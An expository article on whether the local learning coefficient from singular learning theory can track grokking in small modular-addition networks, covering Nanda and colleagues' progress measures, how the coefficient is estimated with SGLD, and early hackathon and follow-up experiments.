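# Can the local learning coefficient track grokking in modular addition networks?

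## Grokking, Nanda's progress measures and the question Timaeus posed

Grokking is when a neural network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. The network first gets every training example right but does no better than chance on unseen examples. Thousands of training steps later, often abruptly, it starts getting the unseen examples right too. Researchers mostly study grokking in small networks that learn modular addition. Given a and b, the network predicts (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p, where p is usually a prime such as 53 or 113.

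During the long wait before the network generalizes, the usual measures of progress barely change, but the network is changing internally. For modular addition, researchers know in detail how it changes because they have worked out the algorithm the network ends up with. They tracked the change with measures designed for that one algorithm. A measure that works on a network whose algorithm is unknown would be far more useful. One candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a number from statistical theory that is lower for simpler solutions.

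### Filling in the table

Power, Burda and colleagues named grokking in *Grokking* (2022). They treated an operation such as addition modulo 97 as a square table, with a row for every a and a column for every b. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on a random part of the entries and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

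In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, multiplying permutations, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

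Two kinds of weights can therefore reach equally low training loss. A memorising solution stores the training pairs like a lookup table and fails on all others, while a generalising solution computes the sum. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, is at least partly responsible for the switch from memorising to generalising. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data a network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

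### The circuit inside one network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network. Their main model is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, which combine information from the two inputs, followed by 512 neurons. They set p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, then trained on 30% of the pairs with weight decay set to 1 and tested on the rest. The run lasted 40,000 epochs, and each epoch was a single training step because every step used the whole training set. Training accuracy reached 100% early in the run, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

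For each pair the network produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and the highest score is its prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network arrives at these scores by trigonometry:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns input symbols into lists of numbers, maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Each input becomes a point on a circle, and k fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around it.
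2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the two angles.
3. For every candidate c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which rotates the result back by c.
4. The network does this for several values of k at once and adds up the cosines. Every one of them equals 1, its maximum, when c = (a + b) mod 113. For other values of c they mostly cancel.

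The calculation can be done by hand for a clock with seven hours. If a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 9 mod 7 = 2. For k = 1, w = 2π/7, so cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(6w) = 0.62 and sin(6w) = −0.78. The identities in step 2 give cos(9w) = −0.22 and sin(9w) = 0.97, which is also the point for the number 2. Step 3 then gives a score of 1 to c = 2, 0.62 to its neighbours 1 and 3, −0.22 to 0 and 4, and −0.90 to 5 and 6. The right answer has the highest score, but only by 0.38. Adding the cosines for k = 2 raises the score of c = 2 to 2.00 and lowers the scores of 1 and 3 to 0.40, which are still the next highest.

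On a 113-hour clock, a single frequency would be nearly useless, because the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies.

The evidence for this reading is unusually strong for the field. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits significantly raises the loss, the penalty that training minimises, which is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%, so the parts of the output that the explanation leaves out slightly worsen the finished network's predictions.

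### Measuring the circuit before it shows

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could check how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily during training and show a circuit forming before test loss does. Both start with a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits over a and b, which rewrites the table of scores as a sum of waves.

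Restricted loss is the loss computed from only the circuit's share of the output. All terms are set to zero except the constant term and the 20 terms that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for the five key frequencies. If restricted loss is low, the circuit can already do the task alone.

Excluded loss does the reverse, removing only the key frequencies and computing the loss on the training data alone. A lookup table should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing five of them should barely change its loss. A network that relies on the circuit should have a high loss without them. Rising excluded loss therefore means that the network is relying less on memorized training answers and more on calculating them.

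Nanda et al. also tracked two cruder quantities: the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. They computed the Gini coefficient for the sizes of the Fourier components of the embedding matrix and of the matrix that maps neurons to logits. It is high when nearly all the magnitude is in a few frequencies.

On these measures, training falls into three phases.

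| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The middle row describes the hidden shift. For 8,000 epochs training loss and test loss both stay flat while the network moves from one way of answering its training examples to another. The sum of squared weights falls throughout this phase, which led Nanda and colleagues to suggest that weight decay drives the move. The training loss is already close to zero and has little effect on the weights, while the circuit does the same job with smaller weights.

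Test loss stays high during those epochs because the memorising components are still present. They agree with the circuit on training pairs, but on unseen pairs they add noise to the circuit's correct answer. Restricted loss is calculated after manually removing that noise, so it can fall while test loss does not. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorising components. The squared weights drop sharply, the Gini coefficient rises sharply, and test loss plummets. The sudden change that gives grokking its name is therefore mostly the removal of the old solution, some time after the new one has formed.

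The epoch numbers come from a single run, although Nanda and colleagues found similar phases with other random seeds, primes and architectures. The role of weight decay is not settled. Their networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and did not grok at all without it or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for their million-step run on division, and that network still generalised. Weight decay therefore speeds up grokking a great deal, but it may not be the only thing that can cause it.

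Later work has kept the general idea that two solutions compete. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking by a difference in how efficient the two circuits are under weight decay. They predicted two new effects from this explanation and then observed both. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when training continues on too small a dataset. The other is "semi-grokking", a late improvement that stops partway. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises their account.

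### What the measures need

The drawback of restricted and excluded loss is that computing either requires the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got by reverse-engineering the finished network. The measures show that the circuit was forming at epoch 5,000, but researchers can compute them only after understanding the network at epoch 40,000. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, progress measures are typically derived from the completed mechanism and then applied to earlier checkpoints, and grokking is the setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely.

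Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their metrics were specific to small networks on one algorithmic task and took a good deal of manual effort to develop. They wrote that "task-independent progress measures seem necessary" for larger models. They also had no way to predict when the transition would come.

The other two quantities require less knowledge of the circuit. The Gini coefficient requires knowing only that Fourier components are the right thing to look at, though that is a large hint. The sum of squared weights requires no knowledge of the circuit, and it also falls smoothly during the hidden phase, so it is already a simple baseline for any new general measure.

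Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, proposes two diagnostics computed from the attention heads: how similar the heads are to one another on average, and how much their entropy (the spread of their attention) varies. In networks of 0.82 million to 85 million parameters trained on modular arithmetic, these diagnostics followed the training dynamics using less compute than methods that probe the loss landscape. The LLC is a measure of the loss landscape, so its extra compute is justified only if it provides something that diagnostics like these do not.

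### Timaeus and its list of projects

The proposal to use the LLC came from developmental interpretability, a programme for understanding neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) set out the programme. Its mathematics comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The plan for the first six months included a sanity check on networks already known to contain circuits. Researchers would look for transitions during training with several metrics, including the learning coefficient, and compare the results with the structure found at the end. Modular addition suits that plan well because both the circuit and when it forms are known.

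In October 2023 members of the same group launched Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In its launch announcement, Timaeus said it had been "amassing a list of project ideas to inspire researchers". In a progress report the following February, it said it had produced a list of open problems in developmental interpretability and SLT, among other resources. The list was published on the group's site, devinterp.com. MATS, a training programme in AI safety, had a page for applicants called *Developmental Interpretability*, which suggested using the list to find ideas for a ten-hour selection task on a small open problem.

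In 2026, Timaeus's researchers joined members of the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* describes this as a merger with Timaeus. In *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, Irving gives two reasons for the name Resolution, one of which is "resolution of singularities", a technique from algebraic geometry on which Watanabe's theory rests.

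There was a theoretical reason to doubt that the LLC would work on grokking. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician whose research agenda Timaeus took up, distinguished two kinds of phase transition in a comment on the launch announcement. In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior (the probability that Bayesian learning assigns to different weights, given the data) shifts from one region of weights to another as the number of training examples grows. In a dynamical phase transition, a single training run moves from near one solution to near another while the dataset stays the same. SLT is a theory of Bayesian transitions, but grokking as people observe it is dynamical, and Murfet conceded that the link between the two is not obvious. Whether the LLC follows grokking therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the first attempts came from a hackathon that same month.

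Three tests can settle how far it does.

1. Does the LLC differ between memorising and generalising solutions? The two fit the training data equally well, so any difference has to come from the shape of the loss around them. If there is none, the LLC cannot track grokking.
2. Does the LLC change during the transition? Answering this takes estimates at many checkpoints of one run, since a gap between two finished networks leaves open what happened along the way. An LLC that merely moved in step with test loss would pass, and would already be of some use, because estimating it requires neither test data nor knowledge of the circuit.
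3. Does the LLC change as early as the progress measures do? In Nanda and colleagues' run it would have to move between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test loss was still flat. The timing of grokking shifts with the amount of data and the strength of weight decay, so a fair comparison needs the LLC, restricted loss and excluded loss from the same run.

Murfet was unsure about the last of these from the beginning. In the discussion under the July 2023 agenda, a reader asked whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Murfet replied that training and test performance are "lagging indicators of phase transitions", and that in the group's limited experience the learning coefficient seems to move earlier. That experience came from a toy model of a different task. For a circuit that builds up slowly beneath a flat loss curve, Murfet did not know whether the signal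 would come early enough to detect the structure as it starts to form.

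## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The LLC measures how quickly good weights run out around a solution. Suppose training has brought a network's weights to a point w* at the bottom of a dip in the loss. Some nearby weights do almost as well, with a loss less than ε above the minimum, and together they fill a volume V(ε) of weight space. This volume shrinks as the tolerance ε shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, as the exponent in

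V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for very small ε. Here c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ.

### Volume around a minimum

Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two losses that have two weights each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. With d weights, the disc becomes a d-dimensional ball with a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Making the bowl steeper or shallower changes c but not λ.

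The other loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is within the tolerance is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the area in the bowl does too, but the area around the cross shrinks only by a factor of about 10. Minima like this are degenerate, meaning the weights can move in some directions with unusually little effect on the loss.

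Neural networks have many flat directions. For example, if two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one outgoing weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the output. In the simplest cases, each flat direction lowers λ by 1/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters.

A lower λ means a simpler solution only relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues show this with an artificial model, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function, f₂ is a random lookup table and w is the only weight. Here λ is 1/2 at the simple function and 1/16 at the lookup table. The definition alone therefore does not guarantee that a memorising solution has a higher λ than a generalising one, so researchers have to measure or prove this for each kind of network.

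### What free energy predicts for grokking

SLT links λ to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights. After seeing n training examples, it multiplies the prior probability of each w by exp(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss per example. A region of weights ends up with a large share of the posterior if its loss is low or if it contains a large volume of good weights. The free energy F of the region is the negative log of its posterior weight, so lower free energy means more weight. For large n, and leaving out smaller terms,

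F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ log n.

The λ log n term comes from the volume law. Weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing because of the exponential. Weights within about 1/n of the minimum loss fill a volume of order n^(−λ), and the negative log of that volume is λ log n.

If two solutions a and b have the same training loss, their free energies differ by (λ_a − λ_b) log n, and the solution with the lower λ has more posterior weight. In grokking, a Bayesian learner should therefore prefer the generalising solution if its λ is lower.

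Invented values of λ show how strong the preference can be. Let λ be 500 for the memorising solution and 200 for the generalising one, and let n be 3,830, about the size of Nanda and colleagues' training set. Since log n = 8.25, the λ log n terms differ by 300 × 8.25 ≈ 2,475 nats (units of natural logarithm). The memorising solution would need a training loss about 0.65 nats per example lower to cancel this difference. That is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 1 and a probability of 0.52. In grokking, both solutions have a training loss close to zero, so their losses differ by much less than this.

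Lau and colleagues define λ with the population loss, the average loss over all the inputs the network might encounter. A memorising solution is not a minimum of that loss, because it fails on unseen pairs. For grokking, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the loss on a fixed training set, where the memorising and generalising solutions are both close to minima.

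### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

The free energy formula holds for large n, but how large n must be has to be determined empirically. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked the formula on a model small enough that λ can be calculated exactly at some solutions. The model compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and at the solutions that matter their tips form regular polygons.

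The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. The hexagon has a higher λ, 8.5, but a lower loss, 0.04819. The posterior concentrates on the pentagon when n is small, because the difference in λ log n outweighs the difference in the loss term, and on the hexagon when n is large, because the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues predicted the switch at n ≈ 601 and found it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the posterior. Their prediction included a constant term from the prior. The two-term formula alone would put the switch near 445, so the smaller terms can change the prediction considerably.

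This switch is a Bayesian phase transition. Chen and colleagues also trained the model with gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps as the weights moved from one polygon to another, in what are called dynamical transitions, and the estimated λ rose at each step. They proposed that each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. But they found no necessary link between the two kinds of transition, and their gradient descent runs never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon.

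Grokking does not fit this pattern well. In the toy model, the loss falls and λ rises. A Bayesian transition that lowers the loss requires λ to rise, unless the smaller terms compensate. In grokking, the training loss barely changes and λ is supposed to fall. If the losses are equal, the two-term formula favours the generalising solution at every n above 1, so the preference never switches at a critical n.

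The theory therefore ranks the solutions but does not predict when training will move between them. Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction and attribute the timing to the dynamics of optimisation. Because n is fixed during a grokking run, an increase in data cannot trigger the move. The optimiser also follows a single path and does not sample from the posterior. Cullen and colleagues note that noisy gradient descent often behaves approximately like a posterior sampler, but that noise usually comes from training on small random batches, and Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. Weight decay, which strongly affects when their networks grok, appears in neither term of the formula.

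### Sampling around a checkpoint

For most networks nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it. The method of Lau and colleagues, which they published at the AISTATS conference in 2025, relies on another consequence of the volume law. Suppose a sampler visits weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w)), where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the sampled loss exceeds the minimum by λ/(nβ) on average. Multiplying that excess by nβ gives the estimate:

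λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*).

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following a result of Watanabe's. Their sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It works as follows:

1. Record the training loss at the checkpoint w* and start the sampler there.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples and change the weights by (η/2) × [−nβ × gradient of the loss + γ(w* − w)] plus random noise of variance η. The gradient term moves the weights downhill. The γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint like a spring.
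3. Repeat this for thousands of steps and record the loss at each one.
4. Discard the early steps, called the burn-in, and average the remaining losses.
5. Subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by nβ.

In the invented example, nβ is 3,830/8.25, or about 464. The sampler should therefore settle at an average loss 0.43 nats above the checkpoint's if λ = 200, or 1.08 nats above it if λ = 500. Both gaps are large enough that the estimate describes a neighbourhood of noticeable size, while the definition concerns the limit as ε goes to zero. The logarithm in the volume law can also bias the estimate. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the loss u²v² as a test case, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At a realistic temperature, a sampler should give a value below 1/2 for this loss.

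### Settings and signs of failure

| Setting | What it controls | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | Length of each step and amount of noise | The sampler does not settle, and λ̂ is too low | Numerical errors make λ̂ too high or infinite |
| Restoring force γ | How close the sampler stays to w* | The sampler can drift into a different dip | The spring overwhelms the loss, and λ̂ no longer reflects its shape |
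| nβ | How strongly the sampler prefers low loss | The sampler roams over poor weights far from w* | Errors in measuring the loss are multiplied by a larger number |
| Number of steps | Time to settle and to average | The loss is still climbing, and λ̂ is too low | Only computing time is lost |

Lau and colleagues found that step size matters most. To check it, they calculate an acceptance rate, which exact samplers use to correct numerical errors, and aim for 0.9 to 0.95. A lower rate means the errors are large and the step size should be reduced, although their appendix mistakenly says to increase it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets γ so that the sampler covers the whole dip around the checkpoint without reaching neighbouring dips.

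Settings that work well for one network can be useless for another. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 in their main experiments. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used γ = 50,000 to sample around Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion weights, though for a different measure. Within one set of experiments, Lau and colleagues chose the settings in a calibration run and then kept them fixed for every checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in λ̂ could come from the settings rather than the network.

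Bad sampling runs often show visible signs. If the sampled loss never levels off, the sampler has not settled, and even a slow upward slope can mean that λ̂ is a serious underestimate. If the loss explodes or becomes NaN, the step size is too large. A negative λ̂ means that the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, either because the checkpoint was not at a minimum or because the sampler escaped to a region of lower loss. Chen and colleagues got negative values at very degenerate solutions when using one step size throughout. Their estimates still ranked the solutions correctly, and adapting the step size removed the negative values.

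### Checkpoints that are not minima

Tracking grokking requires estimates from the middle of training, when the weights are usually not at a minimum of the loss. The theory defines λ only at minima, so λ̂ has no true value to estimate at such a checkpoint. Weight decay keeps even a fully trained network away from a minimum, because the weights settle where the pull of weight decay balances the slope of the loss. When Lau and colleagues estimated λ for image networks trained with a similar penalty on large weights, they left the penalty out of the sampler's loss.

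*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the γ term as ad hoc for networks far from a minimum, and proposes a different measure of volume that does not need it. Even at a true minimum, Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the version with γ has the same λ as the definition. A curve of λ̂ over training is therefore best read as measuring how sharply the loss rises around each checkpoint, with the estimator's settings held fixed. Its height at a given step is not the theoretical λ, but changes in the curve can still reveal that the network has moved to a different solution.

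### Accuracy where the answer is known

Researchers mainly test estimates of λ on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, because mathematicians have worked out λ for them. Lau and colleagues tested networks with up to 100 million weights, and their estimates were close to the theoretical values. However, those values were the lowest λ among all optimal solutions, so the λ of the particular solution tested could be higher.

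Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built solutions whose exact λ they could calculate. These included the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks of up to 100 million weights. They also included more typical, less degenerate ones, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating λ for these becomes too slow in larger networks. They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two variants, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, that adapt the step size to each weight.

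At the most degenerate solutions, every sampler's average estimate of λ was accurate at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. The adaptive variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked pairs of solutions correctly more reliably in the larger networks. The ranking matters more than the exact values for grokking, because the question is whether λ falls.

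The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive variants overestimated λ at typical solutions. If the same biases hold in modular addition networks, either kind of sampler would exaggerate a real fall in λ as a network moves to a more degenerate solution. They may not hold, because deep linear networks do not show every form of degeneracy.

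There is no general proof that these samplers work on neural networks. The existing proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. They also tried the samplers on a small language model, where the true λ is unknown. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed obviously, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates. An LLC curve from plain SGLD is therefore much more convincing if it keeps its shape when researchers change the step size.

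## The first experiments, from October 2023

Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky) and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the LLC of modular addition networks at a hackathon in Melbourne on 7 and 8 October 2023. Their write-up appeared on 17 October, five days before Timaeus announced its launch, according to the *Singular Learning Theory* page on the forum LessWrong. They mostly studied finished networks, comparing those that had generalised with others that could only memorise. They then tried the estimator on checkpoints from mid-training.

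### Addition against a random table

Panickssery and Vaintrob used very small networks with a single layer. In the example that accompanies their code, *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, each input number is represented by 12 values, and the hidden layer has 48 neurons. They report network sizes of about 500 to 8,000 neurons, but given this example they probably meant weights. The networks were still large for this purpose, since researchers had previously checked LLC estimates against theory only in networks with two and twelve neurons.

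To get networks that had certainly memorised their training data, they replaced addition with a random commutative operation, filling the table of answers at random except that (a, b) and (b, a) had the same answer. That symmetry is the only rule to learn, so a network can fit the training pairs only by storing them.

| | Modular addition | Random commutative operation |
|---|---|---|
| Values of p | Primes from 23 to 53 | Multiples of 5 up to 40 |
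| Growth of the estimated LLC | Linear, about 8p | Roughly quadratic, about 0.8p² plus a constant, up to p = 25 |
| Value of the fit at p = 25 | 200 | 500 plus the constant |

Each point for addition is an average over five runs. Both growth rates are what one would expect from how the solutions work. The addition circuit has to place each of the p numbers on a circle, so the amount it must learn grows in proportion to p. A lookup table has to store the right answer for every training pair, and the number of pairs grows with p². Panickssery and Vaintrob trained on 80% of the p² possible pairs, so 0.8p² is the number of training pairs.

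If both fits held at every p, the memorising solution's LLC would be p/10 times the generalising solution's, ignoring the constant. It would be 2.5 times as high at p = 25 and more than five times as high at p = 53. The LLC can track grokking only if it differs between the two solutions in this kind of way.

There is less direct evidence for these ratios than the fits suggest. Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted their memorising results only between p = 5 and p = 25, their primes start at 23, and no value of p appears in both series. Between 25 and 40, the memorising networks still had clearly higher estimates than generalising networks of the same architecture, but the quadratic fit was getting worse.

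The fit worsens because the networks become too small for the table they have to store. The table grows with p², but the number of weights grows only in proportion to p, so above p = 25 the networks no longer reached a training loss near zero. The estimator is unreliable away from a minimum. Quadratic growth in λ must also end eventually, because λ cannot exceed half the number of weights. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected larger networks to extend the quadratic range.

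The close match with 0.8p² is also slightly puzzling. Because the operation is commutative, many training pairs also appear in reverse order with the same answer, and a network that exploited this would have to store little more than half as many facts. The results therefore support the quadratic shape better than the factor of 0.8.

### Twice the prediction, whatever the number of circuits

For addition, theory predicts an absolute value as well as a growth rate. Panickssery and Vaintrob calculated that the simplest network of their architecture that solves the task has an effective dimension of 4p. Their estimates were about 8p, which they considered good agreement because they had expected to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. One explanation they offered is that the trained networks need at least two circuits, each handling one Fourier frequency, to reach such a low loss. Every network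 they trained had learned at least four circuits.

The factor of two may depend on a convention. Panickssery and Vaintrob define the learning coefficient as the full effective dimension, which is twice the λ defined by Lau and colleagues. But they take their estimator from Lau and colleagues, whose formula gives λ. If they did not double its output, the real discrepancy is a factor of four. This does not affect the comparison between addition and the random operation, because the same convention applies to both.

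The largest network was more than three times the size of the smallest, but its estimated local learning coefficient was only slightly higher. Later work found a clearer increase with width.

A more surprising result was that the number of circuits had little effect on the estimates. At p = 53, runs ended with four to seven circuits, which Panickssery and Vaintrob counted by looking for near-perfect circles in two-dimensional projections of the embedding. The LLC estimates for these networks were all within about 10% of one another. If each circuit added an equal share of complexity, a network with seven would have had an LLC 75% higher than one with four.

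Their explanation treats the circuits as backups for each other. Suppose the network has two circuits but needs only one, and that the first works when a weight u is zero and the second when a weight v is zero. The loss then behaves like u²v², which is zero if either weight is zero. At the point where both circuits work, λ is 1/2, the same as for a single circuit with loss u².

An older measure of effective dimension uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to count the directions in which the loss curves upwards. At the point where both circuits work, u²v² has no curvature in any direction, so the Hessian count is zero. If the network needed both circuits, the loss would behave like u² + v² and the count would be two. A Hessian count therefore either misses the circuits or grows with their number, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates reflected the circuits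 without growing with their number.

Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledged that this picture is too simple. A network with several circuits has a much lower loss than the idealised version predicts, and in Nanda and colleagues' network, deleting any one of the five key frequencies significantly raised the loss, so real circuits are only partly backups for one another. Panickssery and Vaintrob expected the LLC to be independent of the number of circuits only when the settings, especially the strength of regularisation, were in a middle range. With very strong regularisation, the circuits would be small and each extra one should raise the LLC.

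### Estimates during training

Panickssery and Vaintrob had to change the sampler to estimate the LLC at intermediate checkpoints, because an ordinary SGLD run started there tends to drift towards a better solution. They calculated the gradient at the checkpoint once and restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to it for the whole run. At the checkpoint, the loss has no slope in these directions, although it can still curve downwards. They also adjusted the temperature.

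Panickssery and Vaintrob's example code trains a network at p = 53 for 1,500 batches and saves 25 checkpoints. It then runs the restricted sampler for 3,000 steps at each checkpoint, with a restoring force of γ = 5. They reported that the resulting curve correlated closely with test performance, even though the sampler used only training data, and that it showed the switch from memorising to generalising.

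A reader who commented on the write-up could not tell from the LLC curve when the network began to generalise. Test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the LLC curve had no turning point to mark the change. It did start to climb more steeply, and the reader suggested that the falling training loss could explain this.

The objection is serious. The estimator measures from the checkpoint's own training loss, so the estimate rises as training lowers that loss, unless the sampled losses fall just as fast. This happens whether or not the network is changing its method. Under the simple account of grokking, the LLC should also fall rather than rise, because the network leaves a memorising solution for one with a much lower λ. Chen and colleagues saw a rise in their toy model, where each transition lowered the training loss.

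The run may have been a poor test of whether the coefficient tracks grokking. Panickssery and Vaintrob noted that the network generalised early, so there was little or no period when the training loss had settled but the test loss had not. Their example configuration uses 95% of the table for training, which leaves about 140 pairs for testing. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rise more or less together with that much data. Panickssery and Vaintrob also report grokking without weight decay, but they again used 95% of the table, so the result is little evidence about whether long delays can occur without regularisation. Nanda and colleagues could not produce such delays without it.

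Panickssery and Vaintrob called their mid-training estimates ad hoc and found them more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates for finished networks. With the settings fixed, the curves looked similar from run to run, so their shape is unlikely to come from random sampling noise, though it could still come from the training loss.

The write-up compared the LLC only with training and test loss, though the code could have supported a better comparison. The code can track the Fourier modes through training and measure how the loss changes when the network is projected onto particular modes, which is close to what restricted loss does.

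### Murfet's reading

Murfet cited the hackathon result in the comment on Timaeus's launch that distinguished Bayesian from dynamical transitions. In large systems, it is hard to prove that a Bayesian transition lies behind a change of solution during training, but researchers can estimate and compare the two solutions' LLCs. On that basis, Murfet took the hackathon project as evidence for a Bayesian phase transition in modular addition. Murfet added that nobody had yet established such transitions beyond toy models, but that it was already reasonable to be confident they exist.

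This reading is incomplete, because the posterior never switches between two solutions with equal losses and fixed values of λ. But the hackathon's results suggest that the memorising solution's λ grows with the dataset, since it was close to the number of training pairs, while the generalising solution's λ stays near 8p. At p = 53, the two would be equal at about 424 pairs, or 15% of the table. The lookup table would be the simpler solution with fewer pairs than that, and the circuit would be simpler with more.

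This extrapolation is rough because Panickssery and Vaintrob varied p but always trained on the same share of the table, and because the calculation ignores the constant in their fit. Still, the extrapolation agrees with the "ungrokking" that Varma and colleagues observed on datasets that were too small.

The threshold does not predict when a training run will switch. A network trained on 80% of the table at p = 53 has about 2,247 pairs from the first step, more than five times the estimated threshold, so the posterior would favour the circuit throughout. The LLC gap could be the same in a network that groks after 1,000 steps as in one that takes a million.

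### The same curve from the size of the weights

Timaeus later repeated the mid-training experiment in an example notebook for devinterp, its software package for estimating the LLC. This time the estimated LLC closely followed test loss, a much clearer match than before, although the sampler again used only training data. SLT gives some reason to expect a link, because a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is approximately λ/n. But that formula does not cover a single network trained by gradient descent, like the one in the notebook.

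In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked whether a simpler measure would work as well. Further runs, using half of the table as training data, compared the LLC with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The two curves were so similar that the researcher who ran the comparison concluded that the two quantities measure essentially the same thing in this setup.

The LLC and the weight norm do not always move together. In a transformer trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, the LLC falls during some later stages of training while the norm rises. SLT also gives no general reason to expect them to move together, since the LLC (λ) multiplies log n in the free energy, while the norm enters, at most, through a constant term. The best guess in the discussion was that in grokking the simpler solution happens to have smaller weights.

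The weight norm is simpler to calculate than the LLC, because it takes a single pass over the weights and has no sampler to tune. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that, in modular addition, the norm falls while test loss is flat. If the LLC only reproduces the norm's curve, researchers learn nothing new about this task by estimating it.

### Two operations in one network

*Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking*, a capstone project from BlueDot Impact's twelve-week AI alignment course, tried a harder task by training a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication modulo 113 at the same time. A third input specified the operation, with 1 for addition and 0 for multiplication. If the two operations generalised at different times, the LLC might show two separate stages.

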